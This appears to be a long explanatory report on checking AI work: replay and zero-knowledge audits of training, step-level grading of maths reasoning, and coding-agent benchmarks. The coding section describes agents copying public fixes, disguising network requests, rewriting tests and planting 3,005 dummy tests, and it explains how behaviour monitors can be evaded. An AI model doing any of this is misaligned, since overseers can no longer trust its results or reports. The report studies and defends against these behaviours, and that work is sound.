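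The tests used small networks of 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. When a fabricated run copied the statistics of genuine training, no statistical detector could distinguish it from an honest run. Replay caught such runs about as often as the sampling calculation predicted. The whole system wrongly rejected between 0% and 4.4% of honest runs, depending on the network. Verification used 1.5 to 2.3 times the computing resources of one training run, mostly because of the reference model. The replays for each submission took less than 1.5 seconds.

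The ledger keeps every run the scientist submits, including rejected ones, but not the runs the scientist tried privately beforehand. It therefore cannot show whether a submitted model was the first attempt or the best of fifty.

### Getting different GPUs to agree

Hashes can confirm a replay only if it reproduces the original result exactly, because even the smallest rounding difference changes the hash completely. Srivastava and colleagues found a way to make replays identical on different types of GPU. The original run and the replay both calculate with more digits than the final model needs and round after each operation, which removes most of the differences between them.

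Some values still fall on different sides of a rounding boundary. If one GPU gets 2.4999 and another gets 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded values close to a boundary, and the auditor rounds the same way where its own value is also close.

This method gave exactly the same weights on three types of Nvidia GPU, both for training ResNet-50 and for fine-tuning GPT-2. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times. The compressed rounding log for GPT-2 took about 20 MB per step. The auditor needed only about 20 of the logged decisions per step, but the trainer could not tell in advance which ones.

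In this scheme, the auditor repeats the whole training run. If the final hashes differ, the two sides compare hashes further down their Merkle trees, halving the disputed part of the run each time. With 1,000 checkpoints, they need about ten comparisons to find the first interval on which they disagree, and a judge has to replay only that interval.

### OVIG: measuring the noise first

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measures how much results differ between GPUs and sets the audit's limits accordingly. Before the real job starts, a trusted party trains honestly for a short time and replays the steps on various GPUs. The researchers used ten GPU models from Nvidia and AMD. The limits are three times the largest differences between honest replays, which leaves a safety margin.

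OVIG compares gradients instead of weights. At the end of an interval, the verifier has the provider's weights and its own. It runs the same batch of data through both versions of the model and calculates the gradients, which indicate how each parameter should move next. A small difference in weights can have a large or negligible effect on the model's errors, and the gradients reflect this effect.

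The verifier then sorts the differences by size and compares them with the limits at 23 points, from the 1st percentile to the maximum. Exceeding any limit leads to rejection, so averaging cannot hide a large deviation in a few parameters.

Su and colleagues tested four shortcuts: leaving out a tenth of each batch, reusing an old gradient, calculating with fewer digits and altering the input data. Each test had 1,000 intervals, 200 of them falsified. The check rejected all the falsified intervals and none of the others. They also simulated a provider who knew the limits and pushed the language model Qwen3-4B towards chosen wrong answers as hard as those limits allowed. The provider changed 86 of 100 selected answers when there was no check, but none when staying within the limits.

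These results apply only to intervals that the verifier replays. In one recommended configuration, a run of a million steps has 500 intervals and the verifier replays 25, so a single falsified interval has a 95% chance of going unnoticed.

OVIG relies on a deposit to deter cheating, and the provider loses money if any replayed interval fails. In the example, the required deposit is about $493 when the verifier replays 5% of the intervals and $2,436 when it replays 1%. The deposit may deter a provider who wants to save on computing, but not a saboteur who values a hidden change more than the gain assumed when the deposit was set.

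False alarms matter more when a single rejection triggers a penalty. Su and colleagues reused the limits with different datasets, input lengths and GPUs, and found that the check rejected 0.055% of honest intervals on average and 1.1% in the worst case. If rejections are independent, an honest provider with 25 replayed intervals has a 1.4% chance of failing at the average rate and a 24% chance at the worst-case rate. The deposit calculation uses a 0.5% chance of false rejection for the whole job.

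OVIG needs little extra computing time and storage for a replay method. In the example, which trains about 25 million of Qwen3-4B's parameters, verification adds 14.3% to the computing time, not counting the initial measurements. Saving the state every 2,000 steps instead of every step reduces storage from 90.6 TiB to 46.5 GiB. The researchers calculate that, in the same setting, the rounding logs of Srivastava and colleagues would take over 1,100 times as much storage as OVIG.

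OVIG requires a majority of the committee that does the replays to be honest, and the provider has to show the committee the data and weights. OVIG does not cover tampering that has no visible effect on the gradients.

### Proofs that hide the data

A zero-knowledge proof can confirm that a computation followed certain rules without revealing its private inputs. A proof of training would let the hospital's provider keep its weights secret, and the verifier would not need to replay any of the training. In *VeriLoRA* (2025), for example, the proof covers the model's predictions, the gradient calculation and the update to the weights.

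Producing such proofs is slow. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, says that training is much harder to prove than a single answer from a finished model, because training is long, often involves randomness, and each step depends on the state left by the one before. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system called Kaizen, which takes 882 seconds to prove one training step of an image network with 10 million parameters and 0.13 seconds to check the proof. At that rate, proving 78,000 steps, the length of the ResNet-20 run, would take more than two years. Srivastava and colleagues needed six seconds per step to train a network of the same family and audit it by replay.

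Other systems are faster. For example, zkDL can prove the predictions and gradients for a network of 10 million parameters in tens of seconds, according to *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025).

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reduces the work by using LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains small added matrices. Proving one training step took 16.8 or 31.2 seconds, depending on the size of those matrices, so 10,000 steps would take about 47 or 87 hours. Checking the proof of one step took about 8 milliseconds on a laptop. Liang and colleagues still think proving the full training of a large language model would take too much computation to be practical.

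### Testing the finished model instead

If the hospital only cares about the model's accuracy, testing the finished model is more direct and takes less work than replaying its training. In the method that Liang and colleagues propose, the trainer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test texts, so the trainer cannot tailor the model to them. The trainer then proves the model's score on those texts without revealing the weights. The estimated proving time, calculated by adding up separately measured operations, is 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The proof does not show which data or procedure produced the weights.

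Ordinary benchmarks can also miss deliberate tampering. Su and colleagues trained ResNet-152, another image classifier, for 10,000 steps and tampered with 100 steps for each of ten predictions they wanted to change. All ten changed, but overall accuracy fell only from 93.14% to 93.06%. The same attack on Qwen3-4B also changed all ten targets, and accuracy shifted by 0.024 percentage points.

More specialised checks on the model's behaviour did not solve the problem. On Qwen3-4B, 86% of the attacks passed the researchers' version of a test for how well a model remembers its recent training data, the same share that succeeded with no check. Comparing the model's behaviour with that of six honestly trained copies still let 64% through. A test aimed at the changed predictions would have caught the attacks, but the customer would have to know which predictions to test.

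The planted number described earlier can show that a developer used a particular article, but not that the developer ran all the agreed steps or used nothing else. Replay provides better evidence about the steps, but it still cannot prove that the developer left certain data out, because forging is possible.

Replay also checks only whether the provider carried out the agreed calculation. It does not monitor how an AI agent behaves during training. If the hospital's dataset contains examples that teach the model something harmful, an honest provider will train on them as agreed and every interval will pass. Finding that fault requires inspecting the data or testing the finished model.

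## Mathematical reasoning: grading each step or only the answer

Replay checks how a developer produced a model's weights. Once in use, most language models produce a different kind of record by writing out intermediate steps before they answer a maths problem. A grader can compare only the final answer with the known one, or read the steps as well.

Suppose a bus leaves at 9:00, drives 150 km at 50 km/h and stops for half an hour on the way. The drive takes three hours, so the bus arrives at 12:30. A model writes:

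1. The drive takes 150 ÷ 50 = 2.5 hours.
2. With the one-hour stop, the journey takes 3.5 hours.
3. The bus arrives at 12:30.

Step 1 underestimates the drive by half an hour and step 2 overestimates the stop by the same amount, so the errors cancel and the final answer is correct. Outcome supervision gives feedback only on that answer, so the solution earns the full reward. Under process supervision, which gives feedback on each written step, the solution fails at step 1. Asking the question again with new numbers would probably also expose the problem, because the errors are unlikely to cancel again.

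### Process reward models

A reward model scores another model's output. An outcome reward model learns to predict whether the final answer is right, and a process reward model (PRM) learns to predict whether each step is right.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI researchers trained a process reward model (PRM). People read model-written solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset and marked each step as positive, negative or neutral. For most of the data, they stopped marking at the first negative step. The researchers then trained a version of GPT-4 to predict each step's mark.

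The process reward model (PRM) was used to pick the highest-scoring of many solutions a model had written to the same problem. A solution's score is the product of the probabilities that its steps are correct. Three steps at 0.98, 0.95 and 0.97 give 0.90, while a solution with one step at 0.05 cannot score above 0.05. This scoring slightly penalises long solutions, since ten steps at 0.98 give 0.82 and twenty give 0.67.

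### The early comparisons

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) compared process and outcome supervision on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems. One model learned to imitate solutions written by people, a form of process supervision. Another learned only from whether its answers were right. Each model generated 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or an outcome reward model chose among them. People then read the steps of 200 correctly answered problems per model.

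| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating written steps | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Rewarding right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating written steps | Reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Rewarding right answers | Reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |

The two methods differ little in their final answers but more in their steps. However, the readers often disagreed about the errors. The 19.8% figure is an average, which falls to 7.9% if both readers had to see an error and rises to 31.7% if one was enough.

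The outcome reward model was also fairly accurate at grading steps. Its predictions matched people's step labels 85% of the time, but matched the answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that, on problems this easy, recognising a correct step is simpler than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold elsewhere.

Lightman and colleagues used harder problems and far more labels, about 800,000 on 75,000 solutions. Their process reward model (PRM), choosing among 1,860 solutions per problem, picked one with the right answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent science and maths exams, with 100 solutions each, the PRM reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for majority voting. The two reward models had different training data, but process supervision also did better in a smaller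 experiment that used identical training data.

All these scores count right final answers, so they are good evidence that step labels help find right answers but only indirect evidence that the chosen solutions were sound. The researchers mostly gave labellers convincing solutions with wrong answers, so only about 14% of the labelled solutions reached the right answer. Cases like the bus solution were therefore a small part of the PRM's training data.

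### How often right answers rest on faulty reasoning

Right answers contain faulty steps more often as problems get harder. *ProcessBench* (2024), a benchmark for finding the first wrong step, reports faulty steps in 3.5% of right answers on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, and 32.2% and 51.8% on two sets of olympiad-level problems. In *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), people checked 117 right answers to olympiad problems and found sound reasoning behind 49.6% of them.

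A solution can also avoid the required reasoning without stating anything false. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, call this solution hacking, which covers guessing, searching by computer-like trial and error, or recalling a formula where the problem calls for a derivation. One problem asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. A model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested nearby odd numbers for primality, and multiplied runs of primes until a product matched.

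Ren and colleagues count that as a hack because the problem was meant to test number theory, but this is debatable. A number has only one prime factorisation, so the match proves that the answer is right, just as multiplying 89 by 97 confirms the prime factors of 8,633. How the model found the primes matters if someone is measuring its skill, but not if they only want the primes.

The judge is a panel of three language models that votes on each solution. On hard science and maths problems, it flagged 8.2% of the answers that earned credit for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 21.0% for GPT-5.5 and 44.1% for the much older GPT-4.1. On easy textbook problems, it flagged only 2.2% of all solutions.

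Experts with PhDs labelled 300 solutions to test the panel. It caught 61% of the hacks they found and flagged 17% of the clean solutions. Ren and colleagues call their figures lower bounds because the panel's misses outnumber its false alarms. With these error rates, that is true only if more than about 30% of solutions are hacks. The 2.2% on easy problems suggests that false alarms are much rarer there. But nobody has measured how the error rates vary by model and difficulty, so the lower figures could be too high or too low.

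The researchers also told three strong models to derive their answers or admit that they could not. Under the strictest wording, the share of right answers fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, while the share that were both right and properly derived fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. The models declined to answer 22.5% of the problems. Most of the lost correct answers had therefore come from shortcuts, although the instruction also discouraged the models from answering some problems they could solve.

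Better models may need fewer shortcuts. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that the gap between right answers and right reasoning shrinks for the largest and best models, whereas earlier work found that it grew with size. But on a shared set of problems, Ren and colleagues found fewer hacks in each new version of Claude Opus up to 4.7, then a rise from 20.4% to 35.2% with 4.8.

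### Finding the wrong step

*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) tested graders on cases like the bus solution. The researchers took correct solutions to school and competition problems and damaged the reasoning while keeping the right answer. They shuffled the steps, deleted an essential one, removed a fact from the question or replaced the argument with a circular one. They then asked nine models to grade the results.

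All nine models solved at least 94.7% of the original problems. They detected the error at least 97.4% of the time when both the reasoning and the answer were wrong. When only the reasoning was wrong, GPT-5 detected the error 51.6% of the time and Claude Fable 5, the best of the nine, 83.4%. Process reward models (PRMs) also often missed these errors. In a separate test on easier problems, 195 people solved 80.8% of the problems and caught 74.5% of the damaged solutions.

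The models seem to check the answer first and accept faulty steps if it is right. Sun and colleagues tested four models with public weights. They took damaged solutions that each model had passed and added one to the final answer without changing the reasoning. Between 50.5% and 87.3% of the verdicts changed from pass to fail.

Some of the misses are arguable. One circular solution, about a collection of 60 cars and trucks with twice as many cars as trucks, uses invented principles to "prove" that there are 20 trucks. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks, which counts as an error, but the solution also mentions that 20 and its double add up to 60.

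Full proofs are harder to grade. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on judging 888 model-written, university-level proofs that experts had already labelled. The table shows four of the models tested, which the leading labs have since replaced with newer ones.

| Grader | Flawed proofs rejected | Flawed proofs rejected for the right reason | Valid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
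| GPT-5.5, highest setting | 73.3% | 55.1% | 21.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6% | 55.8% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.0% | 39.1% | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9% | 35.0% | 3.6% |

The first two columns are detection rates and the last is the false-alarm rate. The graders that caught more flaws also rejected more good proofs. The researchers had removed proofs that were easy to judge, so the same models would probably do better on an ordinary sample.

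Kong and colleagues also object to the usual task of finding the first error. If a proof has a slip in notation in step 2 and a gap that ruins the argument in step 9, a grader that reports only the first error misses the serious one. Their experts therefore read to the end and separated fatal errors from ones the writer could easily repair.

A step-by-step checker can raise false alarms when a proof omits facts that specialists take for granted. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested such a checker on 21 research-level proofs, and the checker failed to confirm three of the valid ones. One proof relied on a certain kind of group being linear, meaning that matrices can represent it. Specialists assume this, but the checker required a justification.

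### Asking more than once

A grader that misses a flaw on one reading may catch it on another. Kong and colleagues trained their own grader to read each proof eight times and accept it only if it passed all eight readings. If each reading independently had a 70% chance of catching a flaw, the chance of all eight missing it would be 0.3⁸, or less than one in ten thousand. But the same rule also increases false alarms, turning a 5% rate per reading into 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%.

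*Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026) compared a similar rule with human judgement on 600 proofs. People rejected 8.7% of the proofs that the rule accepted and accepted 18.1% of those it rejected. They accepted 68.4% of the rejected proofs in which seven of the eight readings had found no error.

Real readings are also far from independent. *TCS-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark in theoretical computer science, reports that when Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted its own proof, the votes were unanimous in 93.4% of cases, so counting them provided little information. Ranking proofs by a different model's critiques worked better and would place a correct proof above an incorrect one about 85% to 90% of the time.

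### Step labels without people

Human labels are expensive, and advanced proofs need a mathematician to label them. The usual automatic method, Monte Carlo estimation, has a model finish the solution many times from a given step. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) explains that the step's label is the share of these attempts that reach the known answer.

In the bus solution, the method gives a nearly perfect label to step 2, which is false. The step leaves the journey time at 3.5 hours, so nearly every continuation reaches the correct answer, 12:30. The method only measures whether a step leads to the right answer, so it is a form of outcome supervision.

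The method also takes a lot of computing, since a ten-step solution needs 160 continuations at 16 attempts per step. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes a variant that reduces this by repeatedly halving the range of steps in which it looks for the first error, which takes about four rounds instead of ten.

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared PRMs trained on different kinds of labels. The PRM trained on 264,000 human-labelled examples was best at finding errors, followed by the one trained on 860,000 examples labelled by a language model. The PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels came last despite having the most data.

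The proof checker Lean offers another source of labels. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes 152,005 steps labelled without human annotators, by translating ordinary proofs into Lean and seeing which steps fail. Claude Opus 5 audited 100 proofs from the unfiltered pool. It disputed only one of the 52 labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. Often the translation had failed and the mathematics was fine. The researchers removed the cases they could trace to translation, but some sound steps are still labelled incorrect.

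### Graders as training rewards

A grader can also supply the reward when a model learns to write proofs. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a grader to score each proof 1 for a complete argument, 0.5 for minor errors or 0 for a fatal flaw. The grader's reward was 1 minus the distance between its score and an expert's, so it could earn full reward for scoring a bad proof correctly even if the problems it reported did not exist. The researchers added another model to check whether those problems were real. The average quality of the grader's reports, as judged by that model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grader's scores stayed as accurate as before.

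The trained system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. Experts graded the final proofs, so the score does not depend on the automatic grader. For the hardest problems, the system began with 64 proofs and read each one 64 times, a total of 4,096 readings before any revision.

Comparing answers takes almost no computation compared with grading proofs, and it rarely goes wrong. The answer grader in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026), a small open model, made three mistakes in the paper's tests, all on empty answers. The computation needed to grade proofs encourages developers to use weaker graders. *QED-Nano* (2026) describes choosing a smaller, faster model as the judge because a slow one would delay training.

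Weak graders are a problem because training optimises for whatever they reward. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models trained directly on PRM scores can learn to exploit the PRM's flaws without reasoning any better. A model can exploit a grader's flaws even without training. In *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026), a model repeatedly revised its proofs in response to a grader's comments, and some of the proofs ended up still wrong but with no faults the grader could find. Process supervision is therefore also open to reward hacking, and a grader that has been used as the reward is a poor choice for the final audit.

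### Where a computer checks the proof

If the model writes its proof in Lean, nobody has to grade the steps, because Lean checks the whole written argument and gives a single result at the end. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) bases its reward on that result, giving 1 if Lean accepts the proof and −1 if it does not.

Feedback on single steps can still help the model learn. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) adds a reward for each tactic (a command that carries out one proof step), so the model can learn where a failed proof went wrong. Language models are a poor substitute for Lean here. In *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, 2026), the best model scored 59.8% on 250 pairs, each made up of a correct Lean proof and a corrupted version.

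As with solver proofs, someone has to check that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. Much of mathematics still exists only in ordinary language, and people and language models grade those proofs.

### Written steps and the computation behind them

All these checks examine what the model wrote. Uesato and colleagues caution that the written steps need not represent the model's internal reasoning, most of which takes place in the network's activations. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) cites later studies in which models did not mention parts of the prompt that had influenced them. A model that had memorised 12:30 from its training data could write a flawless derivation for the bus problem, and no step grader could tell that it had not worked the answer out. This is a serious limitation if the purpose is to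 learn how the model reached its answer.

When the task is to prove a theorem, the written argument is itself the product. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) studies First Proof, a set of research questions whose answers are full proofs, graded by the mathematicians who set the questions. The graders check whether the argument holds. If it does, the theorem is true, however the model came up with the proof.

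The reply does not help determine whether the model can prove other theorems. The model might have seen the proof in training, which stricter grading of its steps would not reveal. New problems are a better test. RealMath, another benchmark discussed in the same paper, collects problems that appeared after a model's training data ended.

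## Coding agents: closing leaks in the tests and monitoring the route

New problems would be the best test for coding agents too, but writing them is slow, so most coding benchmarks reuse old bugs. SWE-bench, the best known, gives the agent a bug report from a public GitHub project and the project's code from before the bug was fixed. It grades the agent's work with the tests that came with the real fix. The agent doesn't see those tests, but the fix is public, so an agent can copy it, as in the calendar example.

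### The fix was still in the repository

These projects use Git, which stores a project's history as a series of snapshots called commits. To set up a task, SWE-bench's software copied the repository and reset it to the commit before the fix. In 2025 Jacob Kahn reported on the benchmark's GitHub page that agents could still reach the later commits. An agent could list them, pick the one whose message matched the bug report and copy its changes.

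Winding a repository back is not enough, as Gui (2026) explains in *Coding or Cheating*, because a Git branch is only a named pointer to a commit. Moving or deleting the pointer leaves the commits in storage, and Git's automatic clean-up does not normally remove recent ones. Anyone who knows the storage format can recover a commit that no branch leads to.

SWE-bench's maintainers responded by removing the later commits from the task files, and did more cleanup in early 2026. Other benchmarks had the same leak. Once the commit history was clean, agents turned to the web. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* shows an agent trying to download a thousand commits of Django, a web framework, to search them for the feature it was supposed to repair. Poolside, which develops coding models, looked into blocking GitHub's address and found it harder than expected.

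### What sealing the environment changes

Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes how Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, closed both channels and reran the tests. Cursor's software deletes the repository's history before the agent starts, restores it for grading, and blocks the network except for sites that supply software packages. Scores on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, fell from 87.1% to 73.0% for Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting and from 74.7% to 54.0% for Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than a percentage point.

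Cursor also had an AI agent read 731 of the Opus 4.8 runs without telling it which had passed. The agent judged that 63% of the successful runs, or about 55% of all runs, had retrieved the fix, mostly from the public web. If Opus could have solved none of those tasks unaided, sealing would have cut its score to about 32%. The score fell only to 73%, so Opus could apparently have fixed the bug itself on roughly three quarters of the tasks where it looked up the answer.

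*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar share. A leading model had copied the reference solution word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks that it passed. It still passed 237 of those tasks, or 68%, when GitHub was blocked.

Someone who only wants to know how many bugs a model can fix without looking up the fixes can seal the environment and skip reading the runs. Reading the runs shows how often the model looks for the answer when it has the chance, which matters more to a developer who is about to train on them.

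Agents also search for the answer when it isn't available. Gui gave nine models 20 hard tasks from Linux and two other large projects, with no later commits, no network and no permission to change files. Nearly every model tried to recover the answer at least once. In one run, a DeepSeek model guessed that it was in a benchmark and looked for leftover commits. It then tried to reach the Linux kernel's website, searched the disk for a second copy of the source code, and only after that did the task. The models gained nothing from these attempts, but on a developer's own computer the same searches could reach other projects and passwords.

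The exception was Claude Opus 4.8. Gui found only ordinary package queries in its runs, and concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the problem described in early reports. Cursor's audit of the same model contradicts this. The two set-ups differed in their tasks, software and network access, and Jain notes that attempts became more common when the instructions told the model to keep working without stopping, so finding no attempts in one set-up is weak evidence that there will be none in another.

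### The shortcuts that survived hardening

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each task many times, and training makes the actions in rewarded attempts more likely. If attempts are rewarded for passing a test suite, and a copied fix passes, the model learns to copy. Gui suspects that today's models learned to search for fixes this way, though the study observed only finished models.

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team ran an automated review of the training runs of one of its models, Qwen-Turbo, looking for seven suspicious behaviours. The team had already removed the later commits from its training tasks and cut network access wherever a task didn't need it.

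| Behaviour | Share of runs | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | | 59.99% |
| Retrieving a solution artefact, such as the fix's list of changed lines | 4.32% | 72.34% |
| Looking up information about the fix elsewhere | 7.03% | 61.69% |
| Searching the repository's history | 21.11% | 56.55% |
| Writing code with the grader in mind | 8.78% | 56.39% |
| Tailoring code to the visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% |
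| Changing tests or expected outputs | 3.69% | 47.29% |
| Changing the test set-up | 8.25% | 41.47% |

Cleaning the history seems to have worked. A fifth of the runs still searched it, but those runs passed slightly less often than average. Only the two behaviours that brought in outside information were associated with a higher pass rate.

Even if retrieval caused the whole 12-point gap, it would have raised the average pass rate by only about half a point. Retrieval may not have caused the whole gap, because agents might retrieve fixes more often for well-known projects, which could be easier anyway. Agents might also search the history mainly when they are stuck.

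Training can still amplify the use of shortcuts. When the Qwen Team trained the model without any further safeguard, the pass rate stayed high, but the share of passes without a detected shortcut fell sharply late in training, a decline that test results alone would not have revealed.

Better tests would not have solved this, because a copied fix is still correct. The remaining options were to close the channel completely or to monitor how agents used it.

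### The behaviour monitor

The Qwen Team's monitor takes the log of each training run, with its commands, network accesses and edits, and compares it with a list of high-risk patterns. Each pattern has three parts:

- the evidence that would appear in the log
- the leak that this evidence points to
- the intervention to apply

In one run, for example, an agent was repairing a Cloudflare plug-in. It worked out which pull request (a proposed change to a project) had fixed the bug, and asked GitHub for the file of changed lines. That file contains the finished repair, which is the leak, and the agent's request for it is the evidence.

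The Qwen Team penalises shortcuts during training. A passing run would normally earn credit for everything the agent did, including the command that downloaded the answer. The team applies the penalty to individual tokens, the word fragments a model writes one at a time, so it can lower the reward for the shortcut itself.

A fixed list would soon be out of date, because the model changes as it trains. The Qwen Team therefore repeats four steps:

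1. Train for a while with the current list.
2. Sample runs from the latest version of the model, favouring those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor.
3. Have an AI reviewer read them and look for new kinds of shortcut.
4. Add the ones that recur to the list, and continue training.

The team then compared the monitored model with an unmonitored baseline on three versions of SWE-bench. A pass counts as clean if the run did not trigger the monitor. Each cell in the table gives the baseline figure first and the monitored model's second. The last column is the sum of the other two.

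| Benchmark | Clean passes | Passes by monitored shortcuts | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.5% → 65.0% | 41.4% → 0.7% | 77.8% → 65.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.7% → 66.3% | 23.8% → 0.8% | 74.5% → 67.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.4% → 50.3% | 20.6% → 0.1% | 54.0% → 50.4% |
| Average | 40.22% → 60.53% | 28.57% → 0.56% | 68.8% → 61.1% |

The monitored model's pass rate is 7.7 points lower, so it is worse by the usual measure. The claim that it is better depends entirely on separating clean passes from shortcuts.

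### Does "clean" mean honest?

The monitor that shaped the training is also used to judge which passes are clean, so any shortcut it can't detect counts as clean. Training can also teach a model to exploit whatever the monitor misses, as it can with graders of proofs. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that reading through agents' runs caught hacks that final tests missed, but became less reliable once training optimised against it.

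Some shortcuts would be hard for such a monitor to catch. A model that remembers the fix from its training data can write it without making any suspicious request. Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcutting the Fix*, count this as a shortcut, whereas Gui counts it as honest work. An agent can also disguise a request. Dan and colleagues caught a Gemini model making a request for a software package look like traffic to the model's own server, the only address their network lock allowed. The Qwen Team adds only recurring patterns to the list, so a rare trick might never be included.

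False alarms would distort the comparison too. If a run triggers the monitor and then passes, it counts as a shortcut even if the lookup found nothing useful. Programmers often read a project's history for good reasons, and Gui treats a plain listing of all commits as normal work. If the monitor flagged many such runs, the baseline's clean score is too low and the improvement is overstated. The penalty may also have trained the model to avoid some useful habits. The Qwen Team gives no false-alarm rate in its account of the monitor.

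These errors would have to be large to explain the whole 20.3-point rise in the clean pass rate. If the baseline used no hidden shortcuts, a third of the monitored model's clean passes would have to rely on them to cancel the gain. If false alarms were the only problem, about 71% of the baseline's supposed shortcut passes would have to be legitimate. If both errors occurred, each could be smaller.

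Another, simpler explanation for much of the gain is that the monitored model may mostly be fixing bugs that it could already fix but would otherwise have looked up. Shortcut passes fell by 28.0 points and clean passes rose by 20.3, or 72% as much. Similarly, when Dan and colleagues blocked GitHub without using a monitor, 68% of copied solutions held up. If this explanation is right, the monitor changed the model's behaviour, but the 20-point gain greatly overstates any improvement in its ability to fix bugs.

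### An audit that could settle it

The easiest check would be to run both models in a sealed environment, without counting the monitor's verdicts in the score. If the monitored model still passed about 60% of the time, its clean passes could not have depended on the web or leftover commits. The baseline would probably score well above 40%, because it could solve many of the tasks whose answers it had been looking up.

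Sealing doesn't stop a model from reproducing fixes memorised in training, so the audit would also need bugs from private projects, or bugs fixed after the models' training data ended. If neither model relies on memorised fixes, both should do about as well on these bugs as on old bugs of similar difficulty.

Finally, outside reviewers should read a random sample of clean passes from both models without knowing which model produced them. They should write their own list of shortcuts rather than use the monitor's. If they read 300 clean passes from one model and found no shortcuts, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of that model's clean passes contained one, provided they could recognise a shortcut when they saw it. They could also read a sample of flagged runs to estimate how many of the flags were false alarms. If the Qwen Team used the findings for training, the audit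 would become another part of the monitor.

Ludwig and colleagues at NVIDIA built a panel of three language models that read each run and vote on whether the agent tried to get the answer from the web, the local history, memory or anywhere else, and whether it succeeded. On a sample of runs, people agreed with the panel about attempts 87.8% of the time and about successes 82.3%.

The audit included Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a later model from the Qwen Team. On SWE-bench Multilingual with the network on, it attempted a shortcut in 90.1% of runs, and 72.1% of runs passed with the help of one. With the network off and later commits removed, it still attempted a shortcut in 91.0% of runs, and 26.3% of runs passed with the help of one.

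These figures show that the low rates in the June study don't extend to the Qwen Team's models in general. They don't refute the June result, because nothing indicates that the team trained this model with the monitor. The panel also has a weakness, since its three judges are the same models it audits, and they may share blind spots.

The study also found a remedy that is much easier to apply. Adding an instruction to solve the task independently, using only the repository provided, cut attempts on this benchmark from 58.7–91.0% to 9.4–14.2%, depending on the model. With that instruction and the network on, the Qwen model scored 76.9%, the same as with the network off and no instruction. But the instruction only works if the model follows it, and Ludwig and colleagues warn that it cannot replace isolation.

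### SWE-Marathon: making the final check harder to fool

Desai and colleagues put most of their effort into the final check for SWE-Marathon, a set of 20 large tasks such as writing a C compiler or rebuilding Kubernetes, a system for managing servers, in another programming language. Agents have between two and ten hours. The researchers ran 13 combinations of model and agent software five times on each task, or 1,300 runs in total. No combination passed more than 30% of its runs.

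The parts of the final check vary by task. Hidden tests compare the program's behaviour with that of a reference version. Some tasks also have speed limits or use an AI agent to try out the finished app in a browser. Tripwires also set the score to zero if they detect tampering. One compares the fingerprints of the programs that run the tests with those of the originals.

Before release, the researchers told AI agents to attack the tasks instead of solving them, and patched 12 exploits the agents found. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a later benchmark, takes a similar approach. Its graders run the agent's code under a restricted account that cannot read the expected outputs or write the score. If fewer tests run than a test group should contain, the agent gets zero.

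SWE-Marathon used a language model to read every run and score it for suspicious behaviour. The model found attempts to cheat in 13.8% of runs. In 132 runs, or 10.2%, the agent handed in work that contained a deliberate bypass, but none of those runs earned any reward. The share of runs with a bypass ranged from 26.0% for GPT-5.5 to zero for MiniMax M2.7.

Some of the bypasses were elaborate. The Kubernetes task requires at least 3,000 passing tests, and the grader restores the original test files before running them. A Gemini 3.1 Pro agent wrote a build script that would run after the restoration, empty the test files and insert 3,005 dummy tests, but the integrity checks detected it.

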